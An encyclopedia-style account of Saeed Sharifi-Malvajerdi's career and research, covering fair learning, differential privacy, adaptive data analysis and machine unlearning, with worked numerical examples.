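# Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi: career and research on fairness, privacy and machine unlearning

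## From engineering in Tehran to a statistics doctorate at Penn

Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi is a researcher in the theory of machine learning. He designs and analyzes algorithms that must predict accurately while respecting a social constraint, such as fairness between groups or the privacy of the people in the data. He took two bachelor's degrees in Tehran, wrote early papers on radio networks and malaria, and completed a doctorate in statistics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 2022. His advisers were the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. With them and their students, he worked on fair learning, the reuse of data in statistical analysis, and machine unlearning, or updating a trained model as if it had never used certain records. He then became a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a graduate institute for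 computer science, where he turned to classifiers that people adapt to when they are being classified.

### Radio networks and malaria

Sharifi-Malvajerdi earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and mathematics from Sharif University of Technology, according to his web page. All the teaching he lists from those years was in engineering, covering signal processing, communication systems, circuits and computer architecture. His first publication, a 2016 conference paper, was also in engineering. It was about cognitive radio, in which devices detect free frequencies and transmit only on those. In *Analytical Studies of Fragmented-Spectrum Multi-Level OFDM-CDMA Technique in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Akhoundi, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2016) designed a way for new users to share spectrum with the license holders who already occupy parts of it.

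Each new user's radio measures the energy on every frequency band and reports each band to a coordinator as busy or free. The coordinator treats a band as busy if any radio reports it busy. This improves detection but also produces more false alarms. If two independent radios each notice a license holder 80% of the time, at least one will notice it 96% of the time, but if each has a 10% false alarm rate, their combined rate is 19%. Every new user then spreads its signal over all the free bands at once, using a numerical code that keeps the users separable. The usual codes consist of plus and minus ones and have lengths that are powers of two. Akhoundi and colleagues allowed other whole numbers, so they could multiply codes of two lengths to get a code whose length is the product of the two. They also derived a formula for the receivers' error rate and checked it against simulations. In machine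 learning, the detection and false alarm probabilities are called the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and both appear in the later work on fairness.

Sharifi-Malvajerdi gives no date for his move to Philadelphia. The 2016 paper lists him at Sharif, and by 2018 he was speaking in the student seminar of Wharton's statistics department. His early work there was applied. *Malaria parasite clearance rate regression* (Sharifi-Malvajerdi, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presented bhrcr, a free package for the statistical language R. The last of the eight authors was the Wharton statistician Dylan Small.

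The package helps researchers monitor resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main combination treatments for malaria. Resistant parasites disappear from the blood more slowly after a dose. Weak immunity or poor absorption of the drug can also slow clearance, so researchers want to know which features of the patient and the parasite are associated with it. The clearance rate is the rate at which the logarithm of parasite density falls while the drug is having its main effect. Some patients' counts stay flat for a while before falling (the lag), and some flatten out again near the lowest density the test can detect (the tail).

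In one simulated patient from the paper, the lag ends at time 3, the tail begins at time 9, and the rate in between is 0.2. A straight line from the first measurement to one at time 12 would have a slope of 0.1, half the true rate. The model therefore fits three connected pieces (flat, falling, then flat) to each patient's counts, and estimates both the rate β of the fall and the times where the pieces join.

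It does this for all patients together, which makes it "hierarchical." The logarithm of each patient's β comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of that patient's characteristics, such as age, sex and the genetic group of the parasite. Researchers usually want to know these weights. Because the patients share a distribution, unusually fast or slow estimates move partway toward the average for similar patients, on the assumption that any extreme measurement is partly due to chance. Researchers used to estimate each rate separately and then run a regression on the estimates. Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues explain that this can introduce substantial bias when patients have few measurements, and that its confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

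Small, Colin Fogarty and others had developed the model in a 2015 paper. The 2019 contribution was the software and a tutorial, with data on 110 patients from Pursat province, Cambodia. In the tutorial's quick example, the estimated parasite half-life is about 18% higher in men than in women, but the estimate uses only ten retained simulation draws, and the authors tell readers not to rely on it. Other malaria researchers have used the package. *Quantification of parasite clearance in Plasmodium knowlesi infections* pooled data on 714 patients from three clinical studies and applied both the older estimator and the bhrcr code.

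Sharifi-Malvajerdi's 2018 seminar talk, "Sensitivity Analysis for the Runs Test in Matched-pair Observational Studies", belongs to the same applied period. A matched-pair study compares each treated person with an untreated one who looks similar on the recorded characteristics. In a randomized trial, a coin toss would decide which of the two was treated, but in an observational study, unrecorded factors may have made one of them more likely to be treated. A sensitivity analysis measures how strong that influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, if hidden factors could at most double the odds, each person's chance of being the treated one lies between one third and two thirds, and the analyst checks whether the conclusion holds in the worst case within that range. Sharifi-Malvajerdi's list of publications includes no paper on the subject.

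### The doctorate with Kearns and Roth

In his curriculum vitae, Roth (2025) dates the joint supervision with Kearns from 2019 to 2022. The joint research probably began earlier, since Sharifi-Malvajerdi gave a student seminar talk on "Differentially Private Fair Learning" in 2018, and the seven-author paper of that name appeared at a leading machine learning conference the next year. He was still finishing the malaria paper in late 2018, so the two lines of work overlapped for a time.

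Sharifi-Malvajerdi's doctorate from Penn was in statistics, although most of the papers behind it went to computer science conferences. His 198-page dissertation, *Ethical Machine Learning: Fairness, Privacy, And The Right To Be Forgotten*, is dated 17 September 2022 in Penn's repository. A search for his work needs three spellings of his name: Sharifi-Malvajerdi, Sharifimalvajerdi (used in Penn's repository) and Saeed Sharifi (used in Roth's list of students).

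The abstract covers three subjects. The first is the design of fair models and the accuracy they lose. The second is differential privacy, which he says many consider the gold standard. He studies it mainly for a use beyond privacy, which is keeping statistical conclusions valid when analysts reuse the same data. The third is deletion. European and Californian laws let people ask a company to erase their data, and he develops algorithms that remove the influence of those data from models.

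Many of his co-authors at Penn were students in the same group. Seth Neel, who was there from 2016 to 2020, worked with him on data reuse and on both unlearning papers. Christopher Jung (2017–2022) joined them on data reuse and the second unlearning paper. Varun Gupta, who arrived in 2019, also worked on the second unlearning paper. Emily Diana (2018–2023) wrote four papers with him, two on fair prediction and two on finance. Juba Ziani, a postdoctoral researcher at Penn from 2019 to 2021, co-wrote the finance papers and later the Chicago work on strategic behavior.

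Most of them stayed in research. Neel joined the faculty of Harvard Business School, according to Roth, and a third-party profile, The Org's *Seth Neel*, also lists him as a senior research scientist at Google. Jung spent two years at Stanford and then moved to Meta, according to the bibliographic database entry *Christopher Jung*. Diana, who also holds a Wharton doctorate in statistics, followed Sharifi-Malvajerdi to a research post at TTIC. She dated her next move, to Carnegie Mellon's business school, to September 2024. Gupta is a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto, according to the Vector Institute profile *Varun Gupta*. Ziani joined Georgia Tech as an assistant professor in August 2021.

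It is hard to tell from the papers who contributed what. Theoretical computer scientists customarily list authors alphabetically, and both Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi note this on their publication lists. Sharifi-Malvajerdi's name therefore comes near the end regardless of how much he contributed. Of the 13 papers on his list, only the radio and malaria papers use a different order. He is second of four authors on the radio paper and first on the malaria paper, so the malaria software is the only project where author order suggests that he did the largest share of the work.

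### Error minimization, differential privacy and oracle efficiency

The research at Penn starts from the ordinary way of training a model, which is to look for the one that makes the smallest average error on past examples. Suppose a lender holds n records, each with an applicant's features x and an outcome y, repaid or not. A loss function ℓ scores how wrong a model f is on one record, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Training chooses, from some class of models, the f with the lowest value of

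(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all n records. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization. The lender hopes that a model with a low average on old records will also do well on new applicants. Statisticians can bound the difference when the records are a random sample, although the standard bounds assume that the analyst has not already used the same records to decide what to test.

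A low average error can also hide a high error rate in a small group. With 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, a model that errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B makes 75 mistakes, while a model that errs on 8% of each group makes 80, so minimizing error selects the first. Deletion is difficult because every record enters the sum in the formula and can shift which model is chosen, so erasing a row from the database does not remove its effect on the model.

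Differential privacy limits that effect from the start. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, and Roth later wrote a standard monograph on it with Dwork. Take a randomized algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

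When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, and someone who sees the output learns very little about whether any one person's record was in the data or what it contained. The parameter δ allows a small additional probability beyond that ratio, and designers normally set it far below 1/n.

For example, suppose each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A respondent says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it isn't, so nobody can conclude much from a single "yes". For either answer, the ratio of the two probabilities is never more than 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

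The total is still informative. If 300 of 1,000 people have a true yes, the expected number of "yes" answers is 400, and the analyst can estimate the true share by doubling the observed share and subtracting one half. The estimate will typically be off by 2.7 percentage points. With 100,000 people the typical error drops to about 0.3 points, so this kind of privacy reduces accuracy less in large datasets.

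Two consequences of the definition matter for the later research. Further computation on a private output alone cannot weaken the guarantee. Privacy losses also add up, so k analyses of the same data, each with parameter ε and δ = 0, have a combined parameter of at most kε.

Oracle efficiency concerns running time. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in the worst case, even among simple linear rules, and a fairness or privacy requirement does not make it easier. But standard learning software usually does well on real data, so theorists assume an "oracle", a subroutine that solves the ordinary error minimization problem for any weighted set of examples. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if the number of calls to this subroutine and the amount of other work both grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For the lender, such an algorithm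 might train a model with standard software, find that group B fares badly, give mistakes on group B more weight, and retrain the same way, repeating until the errors are close enough.

The guarantee depends on the oracle working correctly, which real learning software is not guaranteed to do. If the oracle fails in a fairness algorithm, the lender can measure the resulting error rates on data. A privacy failure is harder to detect because the output may look normal. In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2019), Neel, Roth and Steven Wu looked for ways to use an unreliable oracle without making the privacy guarantee depend on it.

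## Doctoral research on fair learning, 2018–2022

In the lending example above, the most accurate model was wrong far more often on group B than on group A. Sharifi-Malvajerdi's fairness papers at Penn are about how to train models without such gaps and which gaps a fairness rule should target.

### Group fairness and equalized odds

Group fairness is a requirement that some statistic, such as the error rate, be similar across groups defined by, for example, race or sex. The overall error rate combines two kinds of mistake, refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default. Suppose the lender's 75 mistakes break down like this:

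| Group | Would repay | Of these, approved | True positive rate | Would default | Of these, approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 475 | 95% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

A creditworthy applicant from group B has an even chance of refusal, against one in twenty in group A. Equalized odds, a definition that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016, requires both rates to be equal across groups. In practice researchers allow a tolerance γ, so that for any two groups a and a′

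|FPₐ − FPₐ′| ≤ γ and |TPₐ − TPₐ′| ≤ γ,

where FP and TP are the false and true positive rates. The lender's model meets this only if γ is at least 0.45. Equal overall error rates would not be enough, because a model could err on 10% of both groups while wrongly refusing people in one and wrongly approving people in the other.

### Fair models from private group data

To compute these rates, the lender has to know who belongs to which group, but often it isn't allowed to know this. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* that US law bars the use of race in developing or deploying consumer credit models, and that European data protection law restricts even collecting racial data. Earlier researchers had proposed that a regulator hold the race data and train the model jointly with the company, using cryptography so that neither sees the other's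 records.

Jagielski and colleagues objected that this hides the data during training but does not limit what the finished model reveals. A support vector machine, for example, is a classifier that stores some of its training records in the model. If race is one of the features, anyone who inspects the model can see the race of the people in those records, however secure the training was.

They therefore required differential privacy only for the sensitive attribute, so the guarantee covers a person's recorded race but not the other features. The company may still be able to guess a customer's race from a zip code if the two are strongly correlated, but it cannot learn much more about an individual than it could have if that person had withheld their race.

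The first of their two algorithms corrects a trained classifier afterwards:

1. Train an ordinary classifier without the sensitive attribute.
2. Count the share of records in each combination of prediction, group and true outcome. With two groups there are eight.
3. Add random noise to each share. Changing one person's group moves one record between two cells, so noise averaging 2/ε records per cell is enough for privacy.
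4. From the noisy shares, compute the probability of approval for each combination of prediction and group that gives the fewest mistakes while satisfying equalized odds.

In the lending example, if the noise is ignored and γ is set to zero, the best correction leaves decisions for group B unchanged. In group A, it approves only 52% of the applicants the model approved and 8% of those the model rejected. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, but total mistakes rise from 75 to 320 and nobody in group B is better off.

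This case is extreme, but it shows a limit of the method, which can only adjust the predictions of an existing classifier. Suppose the lender could have trained the model from the earlier example that errs on 8% of each group, and that its error rate is also 8% for both people who would repay and people who would default within each group. That model satisfies equalized odds with 80 mistakes. Correcting predictions afterwards also requires the lender to use each applicant's group when deciding, which may be illegal.

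By the paper's bounds, with ε = 1, 95% confidence and 100,000 records in the same proportions, the privacy noise adds at most 0.24 percentage points to the error and 0.8 points to the gap between groups. With 1,000 records, the bound on the gap is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound depends mainly on the size of the smallest cell, here the 50 people in group B with a given outcome.

The second algorithm searches directly for the best fair classifier, which does not need group membership as an input. It builds on a 2018 method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that treats training as a game between two routines, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor measures the gaps between groups and raises the penalty on the largest ones. The Learner then calls the oracle, the ordinary training subroutine, to find the classifier with the lowest total of mistakes and penalties. For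 each decision, the final model uses a classifier picked at random from all the rounds. To make this private, Jagielski and colleagues added noise to the Auditor's measurements of the gaps and had the Learner choose classifiers at random, favoring better ones. Their main technical result is that the game still settles close to the best fair solution.

How close depends on a number B, the largest total penalty the Auditor may impose. With high probability the error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair classifier, and the gap between groups is at most

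γ + (1 + 2ν)/B,

where ν grows in proportion to B and shrinks with the square root of the number of records times ε. Raising B from 10 to 100 cuts the 1/B part of the extra gap from ten percentage points to one, but makes the bound on the extra error ten times as large. Without privacy the lender could simply run more rounds until ν was negligible. With privacy, every round uses the sensitive data again and the losses add up, so more rounds mean more noise in each. This three-way trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy does not arise when only two of the goals are in play. It becomes milder if the classifier may use group membership and the lender settles for equal false positive rates. Here privacy conflicts with a legal norm against treating people differently by group.

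The experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which has about 2,000 records, each describing a US community. The task was to predict which communities had a high rate of violent crime. The simple correction achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, but the game did not. Jagielski and colleagues argued that the game would do so on a larger dataset, because ten copies of every record would give the same curve with an ε one-tenth as large. They based this argument on a calculation, not on a test with 20,000 real communities.

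The paper appeared as a long talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019, and later researchers took up both of its methods. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) gave an algorithm that needs fewer records than the private game as datasets grow large. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) also protected only the sensitive attribute, and cited a proof that a private algorithm with any useful accuracy cannot always be exactly fair, which is why a tolerance like γ is needed. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) also corrects predictions using noisy counts, but for models that predict a number, and requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

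Sharifi-Malvajerdi also worked on privacy in financial markets. *Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact* (Diana, Elzayn and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, presents auctions that match buyers and sellers at a single price. The auctions use enough randomness to hide any one trader's order but still trade a near-optimal number of shares.

### Average individual fairness

Equalized odds gives little protection to any one person, because it compares error rates averaged over groups. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, illustrated this with a society split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people. A classifier that jails all blue men and green women, and nobody else, has the same false positive rate for men, women, blue people and green people, even though it jails every innocent blue man and innocent green woman.

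Existing definitions of individual fairness also had problems. One required that similar people be treated similarly, which meant someone had to supply an agreed measure of similarity. Others compared pairs of people directly and needed strong assumptions about how the data were generated.

The new proposal was to average over decisions. Many people are subject to a series of classifications, so each person has an error rate of their own, and the designer can try to equalize those rates. Here is a small example with five tasks, such as admission decisions by five schools:

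| Person | Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | right | right | right | right | right | 0% |
| 2 | A | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| 3 | B | right | right | wrong | right | right | 20% |
| 4 | B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 40% |

Both groups have an error rate of 30%, so the classifiers satisfy a rule that compares only groups, but they make half of their mistakes on Person 2. A different set of five classifiers might err twice on each person. Everyone's error rate would then be equal, at 40%, but overall accuracy would fall by ten percentage points.

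Formally, let 𝓔(x) be the probability that the system misclassifies person x on a task drawn at random. The system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if there is some rate γ (a common error rate here, not the tolerance used above) such that

Pr(|𝓔(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β,

with the probability taken over people. In the table, with γ = 30%, persons 3 and 4 are within ten points of the common rate and persons 1 and 2 are not, so the condition holds for α = 0.1 only if β is at least one half. It is always possible to satisfy the definition exactly by tossing a coin for every decision, which gives everyone a 50% error rate. The algorithm therefore has to find the most accurate system that meets the condition.

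The definition needs many tasks per person, so a mortgage lender that decides once on each applicant cannot use it. Kearns and colleagues gave two examples where it fits. Internet users see many targeted ads, and New York students apply to many schools through a central match. But the average counts every mistake equally, so a wrongful rejection by a student's first choice counts the same as one by the fifth. An extension in the paper's appendix equalizes false positives or false negatives separately, which distinguishes harmful mistakes from harmless ones but still treats all tasks as equally important.

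The guarantee has to hold for new people, such as next year's students, and for new tasks, such as the one added when a school joins the match. Even for the same people, error rates measured on a handful of tasks could be equal by chance.

The algorithm again uses a Learner and an Auditor. The Auditor puts more weight on people whose error rate is too high and less on those whose rate is too low, and the Learner trains one classifier per task using those weights. All tasks share the same weights, so the designer can save them and apply them to a new task if the correct answers on that task are known for the original people.

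Kearns and colleagues proved that, given enough people and tasks to learn from, fairness and accuracy extend to new people and new tasks simultaneously. The number of people must grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of tasks need grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. The required number of tasks also contains the factor 1/(α⁴ν⁴), where α and ν are tolerances and ν limits lost accuracy. When both are 0.1, this factor is 100 million.

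The experiments were far smaller and again used Communities and Crime, with 200 neighborhoods standing in for people, 50 yes-or-no variables as the tasks and 20 other variables as features. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm settled at the permitted level of unfairness. As expected, tighter limits narrowed the spread of error rates between neighborhoods and raised the average error rate. At the same level of fairness, the algorithm was considerably more accurate than a baseline that mixed the best unconstrained model with random guesses.

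The team then tested the trained system on 200 new neighborhoods and 25 new tasks. Errors and unfairness were higher than in training, but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so a designer could still use the training curve to choose between them. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that their theoretical guarantees are "vacuous" for a dataset this small, so the good test results support the method but do not confirm the theorem. The method also beat the baseline in a second experiment, on artificial data in which a quarter of the people usually fell into the minority on each task, though the team reported only training results.

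The paper was one of 36 chosen for oral presentation from 6,743 submissions to the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), according to Sharifi-Malvajerdi's publication list.

### Minimizing the worst group's error, then the next

The lending example showed how equal rates can make one group worse off without helping the other. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) argued that this is the usual situation. Unless the lowest achievable error is the same for every group, equalizing errors may mean raising one group's error without benefiting anyone.

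Minimax fairness avoids this by minimizing the highest group error and letting the other groups' errors be lower. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which Sharifi-Malvajerdi did not co-write, explains that no group does worse under this rule than it would if all groups had to have the same error. He had used the same criterion in finance. In *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design* (2020), he, Diana, Dick and colleagues chose a small set of investment portfolios for many consumers with different risk limits, minimizing the average loss of returns in the worst-off group.

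With three or more groups, many models can tie on the highest group error. One might have group errors of 30%, 25% and 10%, and another 30%, 12% and 10%. Lexicographic fairness minimizes the highest error first, then the second-highest among the models still tied, and so on. Here it selects the second model.

Nobody can measure the lowest possible worst error exactly from a finite sample, and a tiny mistake at the first step can have large effects later. Diana and colleagues gave an example with two classifiers and three groups. The first classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0%. The second has, say, 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule allows only the first, because any use of the second pushes the worst error above 50%.

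Suppose the designer slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error, putting it at 50.1%. Choosing between the two classifiers by a coin toss then gives errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. This meets the limit and halves the second-highest error, but it raises the third-highest from 0% to 25%. Even if the overestimate were a thousand times smaller, a suitable second classifier would produce the same jump. A definition that requires every error to be close to its exact ideal value is therefore useless in practice, because the ideal values on the sample may be completely different from those in the population.

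They solved this by accepting a model if it is nearly optimal for some choice of small slacks at each step, rather than requiring zero slack. They also replaced limits on the second-highest or third-highest error with limits on the sum of the two or three highest, which are much easier to optimize. The two versions are equivalent without slack, but they did not know exactly how the versions relate with it. Their algorithms are oracle-efficient, and for linear and logistic regression the algorithms run fast even without assuming an oracle.

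The paper gives three reasons not to train a separate model for each group, even though doing so would avoid trade-offs between groups. People belong to several groups at once (by race, sex and age, for instance), the decision maker would need to know each person's group, and a small group could no longer benefit from data on the others.

### Stand-ins for missing group data

The private algorithms assume that somebody holds group data on the people in the training set. Often nobody does, and companies guess race from surnames and addresses. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) asked what such a proxy must get right. In their setup, an organization that has data on sensitive attributes trains the proxy, and others use it to train fair models on data without those attributes.

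The proxy does not need to identify individuals correctly. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 people each, and a minority makes up 60% of the first and 20% of the second. A model errs on 10 people in the first and 30 in the second. A yes-or-no proxy would label everyone in the first neighborhood as minority and nobody in the second, and put the minority's error rate at 10%. A proxy that gives each person the local share instead yields

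(0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) / (60 + 20) = 15%.

The estimate is correct if the model has the same error rate on minority members as on their neighbors, and too low if it errs more often on the minority members. In general, the ideal proxy is the probability of group membership given the other features. It works perfectly for error rates if group and outcome are unrelated once those features are known.

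Learning that probability exactly would take too much data. The paper therefore requires a weaker condition, a form of "multiaccuracy". For every model a later user might train, the error rate computed with the proxy must be close to the group's true error rate. A proxy can meet this condition even when the features predict the sensitive attribute poorly. Another game between a Learner and an Auditor finds such a proxy, with the Auditor searching for the model whose two error rates differ most.

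The team tested linear proxies on census survey data from New York State. The tests covered six prediction tasks, with about 40,000 to 196,000 records each, and three sensitive attributes (race, sex and age, each reduced to two categories). In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, the proxy for age worked almost as well as the true data and brought the gap in error rates close to zero, while simpler proxies could not reduce the gap below about one percentage point. With race, the multiaccurate proxy produced a gap about 0.3 points larger than the true data did, and accuracy about one point lower. With sex, its smallest gap was about 0.7 points larger than with the true data.

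On some other tasks the proxy failed and the resulting models broke the fairness limit, but the team could detect each failure during training. Much of the benefit may come from using fractions instead of yes-or-no labels, because ordinary linear regression without the extra conditions also did well in many cases.

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) showed that the common practice of plugging in an off-the-shelf proxy can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. They proposed a correction that combines three suitable proxies. These can be inaccurate, which they considered an advantage because inferring people's private attributes is controversial. Their warning applies less directly to a proxy trained for multiaccuracy, but such a proxy is reliable only if the later user's population and tasks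 resemble the ones it was trained on. Without sensitive data, the user may not notice when they no longer do. Diana and colleagues therefore called proxies a "second best solution", for use only when collecting the real attribute is impossible.

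## Adaptive data analysis and machine unlearning, 2019–2021

In the fairness papers, differential privacy kept a model from revealing people's race. Sharifi-Malvajerdi and his co-authors at Penn also used it to keep analysts from overfitting when they run many queries on the same data, and to delete people's data from a model already trained on it.

### Asking many questions of the same data

Standard confidence intervals are for questions chosen in advance, but in practice one answer often suggests the next question. Suppose 1,000 patients each have 101 yes-or-no characteristics, and that these and the outcome (recovered or not) are all independent coin tosses, so nothing predicts recovery. An analyst asks how often each characteristic matches the outcome. The answers are near 50%, typically within a point or two. The analyst then builds a rule that gives each characteristic one vote, in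 whichever direction it matched more often. Because the rule adds up these small chance deviations, it is right about 60% of the time on these patients, far outside the usual margin of error of 3 points, but only 50% of the time on new patients.

The simple remedy is to split the data and use a fresh part for each question, but then k questions need about k times as much data. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and others proposed adding enough random noise to every answer to make the whole session differentially private. Later work showed that the amount of data needed then grows only with √k, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. But the proofs involved such large constants that splitting was still better unless the dataset was enormous.

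*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gave a simpler proof of these guarantees, with much better constants. The proof uses a thought experiment in which, after the session ends, the dataset is replaced with a random draw from all the datasets that could have led to the same questions and answers, each weighted by its probability given that session. This swap leaves the joint probabilities of datasets and answers unchanged, so if the noisy answers were reliably close to the averages in the original sample, they must also be reliably close to the averages in the new one. Because the answers were fixed before the draw, this is possible only if they are near the average over all the possible datasets.

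Privacy connects that average to the population. No single record has much effect on the session, so seeing the questions and answers barely changes the probability that the data contain any particular kind of record. The average over possible datasets is therefore within about e^ε − 1 of the population value, or 5 percentage points when ε = 0.05. Adding the two gaps gives a total error of at most

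α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d,

except with probability β/c + δ/d. Here α is a bound on the error within the sample, β is the chance of exceeding it, and c and d are small positive numbers that the analyst can choose to get the best bound.

If an analyst wants 95% confidence that all the answers are within 10 percentage points of the truth, the paper's formula requires about 80,000 records for 100 questions, while a standard bound for splitting requires about 41,000. For 10,000 questions, the paper's formula requires about 930,000 records and the splitting bound 6.4 million. The noisy method therefore needs fewer records only when there are hundreds of questions or more. These guarantees also cover an analyst who is trying to overfit, and ordinary analysts may overfit less.

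### Unlearning by continued training

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned in draft guidance from 2020 that erasing someone's data might require a company to retrain or delete a model trained on that data. Retraining from scratch after every request can be very expensive. Machine unlearning, a term Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined in 2015, aims for the same result as retraining at less cost.

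Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, required the published model to be nearly indistinguishable from one that the company had retrained. Their test is the inequality from differential privacy, applied in both directions to an updated model and a retrained one. Their basic algorithm uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest:

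1. Train the model by gradient descent and store it.
2. When a deletion request arrives, remove the record and run a few more steps on the remaining data, starting from the stored model.
3. Store the result, and publish a copy with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added to every parameter.

The guarantee requires the loss on each record to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least an amount m, so there is a single best model. The loss must also be L-Lipschitz and M-smooth, meaning that moving the parameters by one unit changes the loss by at most L and its slope by at most M.

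Take n = 10,000 records with L = 1, m = 0.1 and M = 1. Deleting one record moves the best model by at most 2L/(mn) = 0.002. Each step multiplies the distance to the new best model by at most (M − m)/(M + m), about 0.82, so 20 steps reduce it to 1.8% of its starting value. The next deletion adds up to another 0.002, and 20 more steps remove 98% of the total. The remaining gap never exceeds

0.002 × (0.018 + 0.018² + 0.018³ + …) ≈ 0.00004,

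however many requests arrive, provided that new records keep the dataset at about 10,000. The paper's own bound allows the dataset to shrink to half its original size, which doubles the figure to about 0.00007.

The noise hides this gap. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0008 per parameter. Without the 20 steps, hiding even one deletion would take more than ten times as much noise. If the possible models lie in a region 10 units across, retraining to the same precision takes 63 steps, so updating takes about a third as many steps as retraining.

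The stored model has no noise, so it may retain traces of deleted records, and the company must keep it secret. Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm "perfect" if everything the company stores and publishes is nearly indistinguishable from the result of retraining. The algorithm becomes perfect if each update starts from the noisy published model instead, but it then needs extra steps to correct for the old noise. For a model with ten parameters, the example above would need 44 steps at the thousandth deletion and 46 at the millionth, compared with 71 for retraining.

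They also distinguish "strong" from "weak" unlearning and give the first strong algorithms. An algorithm is strong if its accuracy does not depend on the number of requests and the computation per request grows at most logarithmically with that number. With a weak algorithm, the computation needed to keep accuracy steady grows as a power of the number of requests.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the company can add a penalty on large parameters. A heavier penalty reduces the influence of each record but also moves the model away from the most accurate one. For this case, the team had strong algorithms but no useful perfect one. A neural network's loss is not convex and can have many low points, so continuing from the current model may lead to a different model than retraining would.

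### When requests depend on the published model

Lucas Bourtoule and others developed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), which works with any kind of model. It splits the data at random into shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. After a deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard held the record. According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), this was about ten times as fast as full retraining on deep networks.

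If people choose what to delete without regard to the published models, the result has exactly the same distribution as retraining. But people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals. For example, security researchers might show that they can identify certain people in the training data, and those people might then leave. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, were the first to study such adaptive deletion requests explicitly. They require that, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests, every set E of models satisfies

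Pr(unlearned model ∈ E) ≤ e^α · Pr(retrained model ∈ E) + β.

A small example shows how SISA can fail. Suppose a dataset has 300 distinct records, each appearing twice, and SISA splits it into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records it holds and "don't know" for all others. The ensemble gives the most common answer, so it is right about a record only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300 pairs.

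An attacker who sees only the ensemble's predictions deletes every record the ensemble got right. SISA retrains the affected shards but leaves the remaining records in their original shards. In each of the 100 remaining pairs, both copies are in the same shard, so the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would reshuffle the records, and the new ensemble would get about two thirds of them right. The chance that it would get them all wrong is 1 in 3¹⁰⁰, so the inequality fails for any useful α and β.

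The attack works because the predictions reveal how SISA divided the data. Basic Descent-to-Delete avoids this problem because it draws fresh noise after each request. For SISA-style methods, Gupta and colleagues apply differential privacy to the algorithm's random choices instead of to the training records. They assign records to each shard independently and publish only noisy votes, so the requests can depend only weakly on the assignment. In their proof, they hypothetically redraw the random choices after the requests arrive, much as the dataset was redrawn in the earlier proof. Any guarantee for requests fixed in advance then extends to adaptive ones, with somewhat weaker parameters.

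This works for any model and training method, but every prediction uses some of the privacy allowance, and the company must retrain fully when the allowance runs out. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of 0.000001 and an ε of 0.01 per prediction, the allowance runs out after 22 predictions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that their constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

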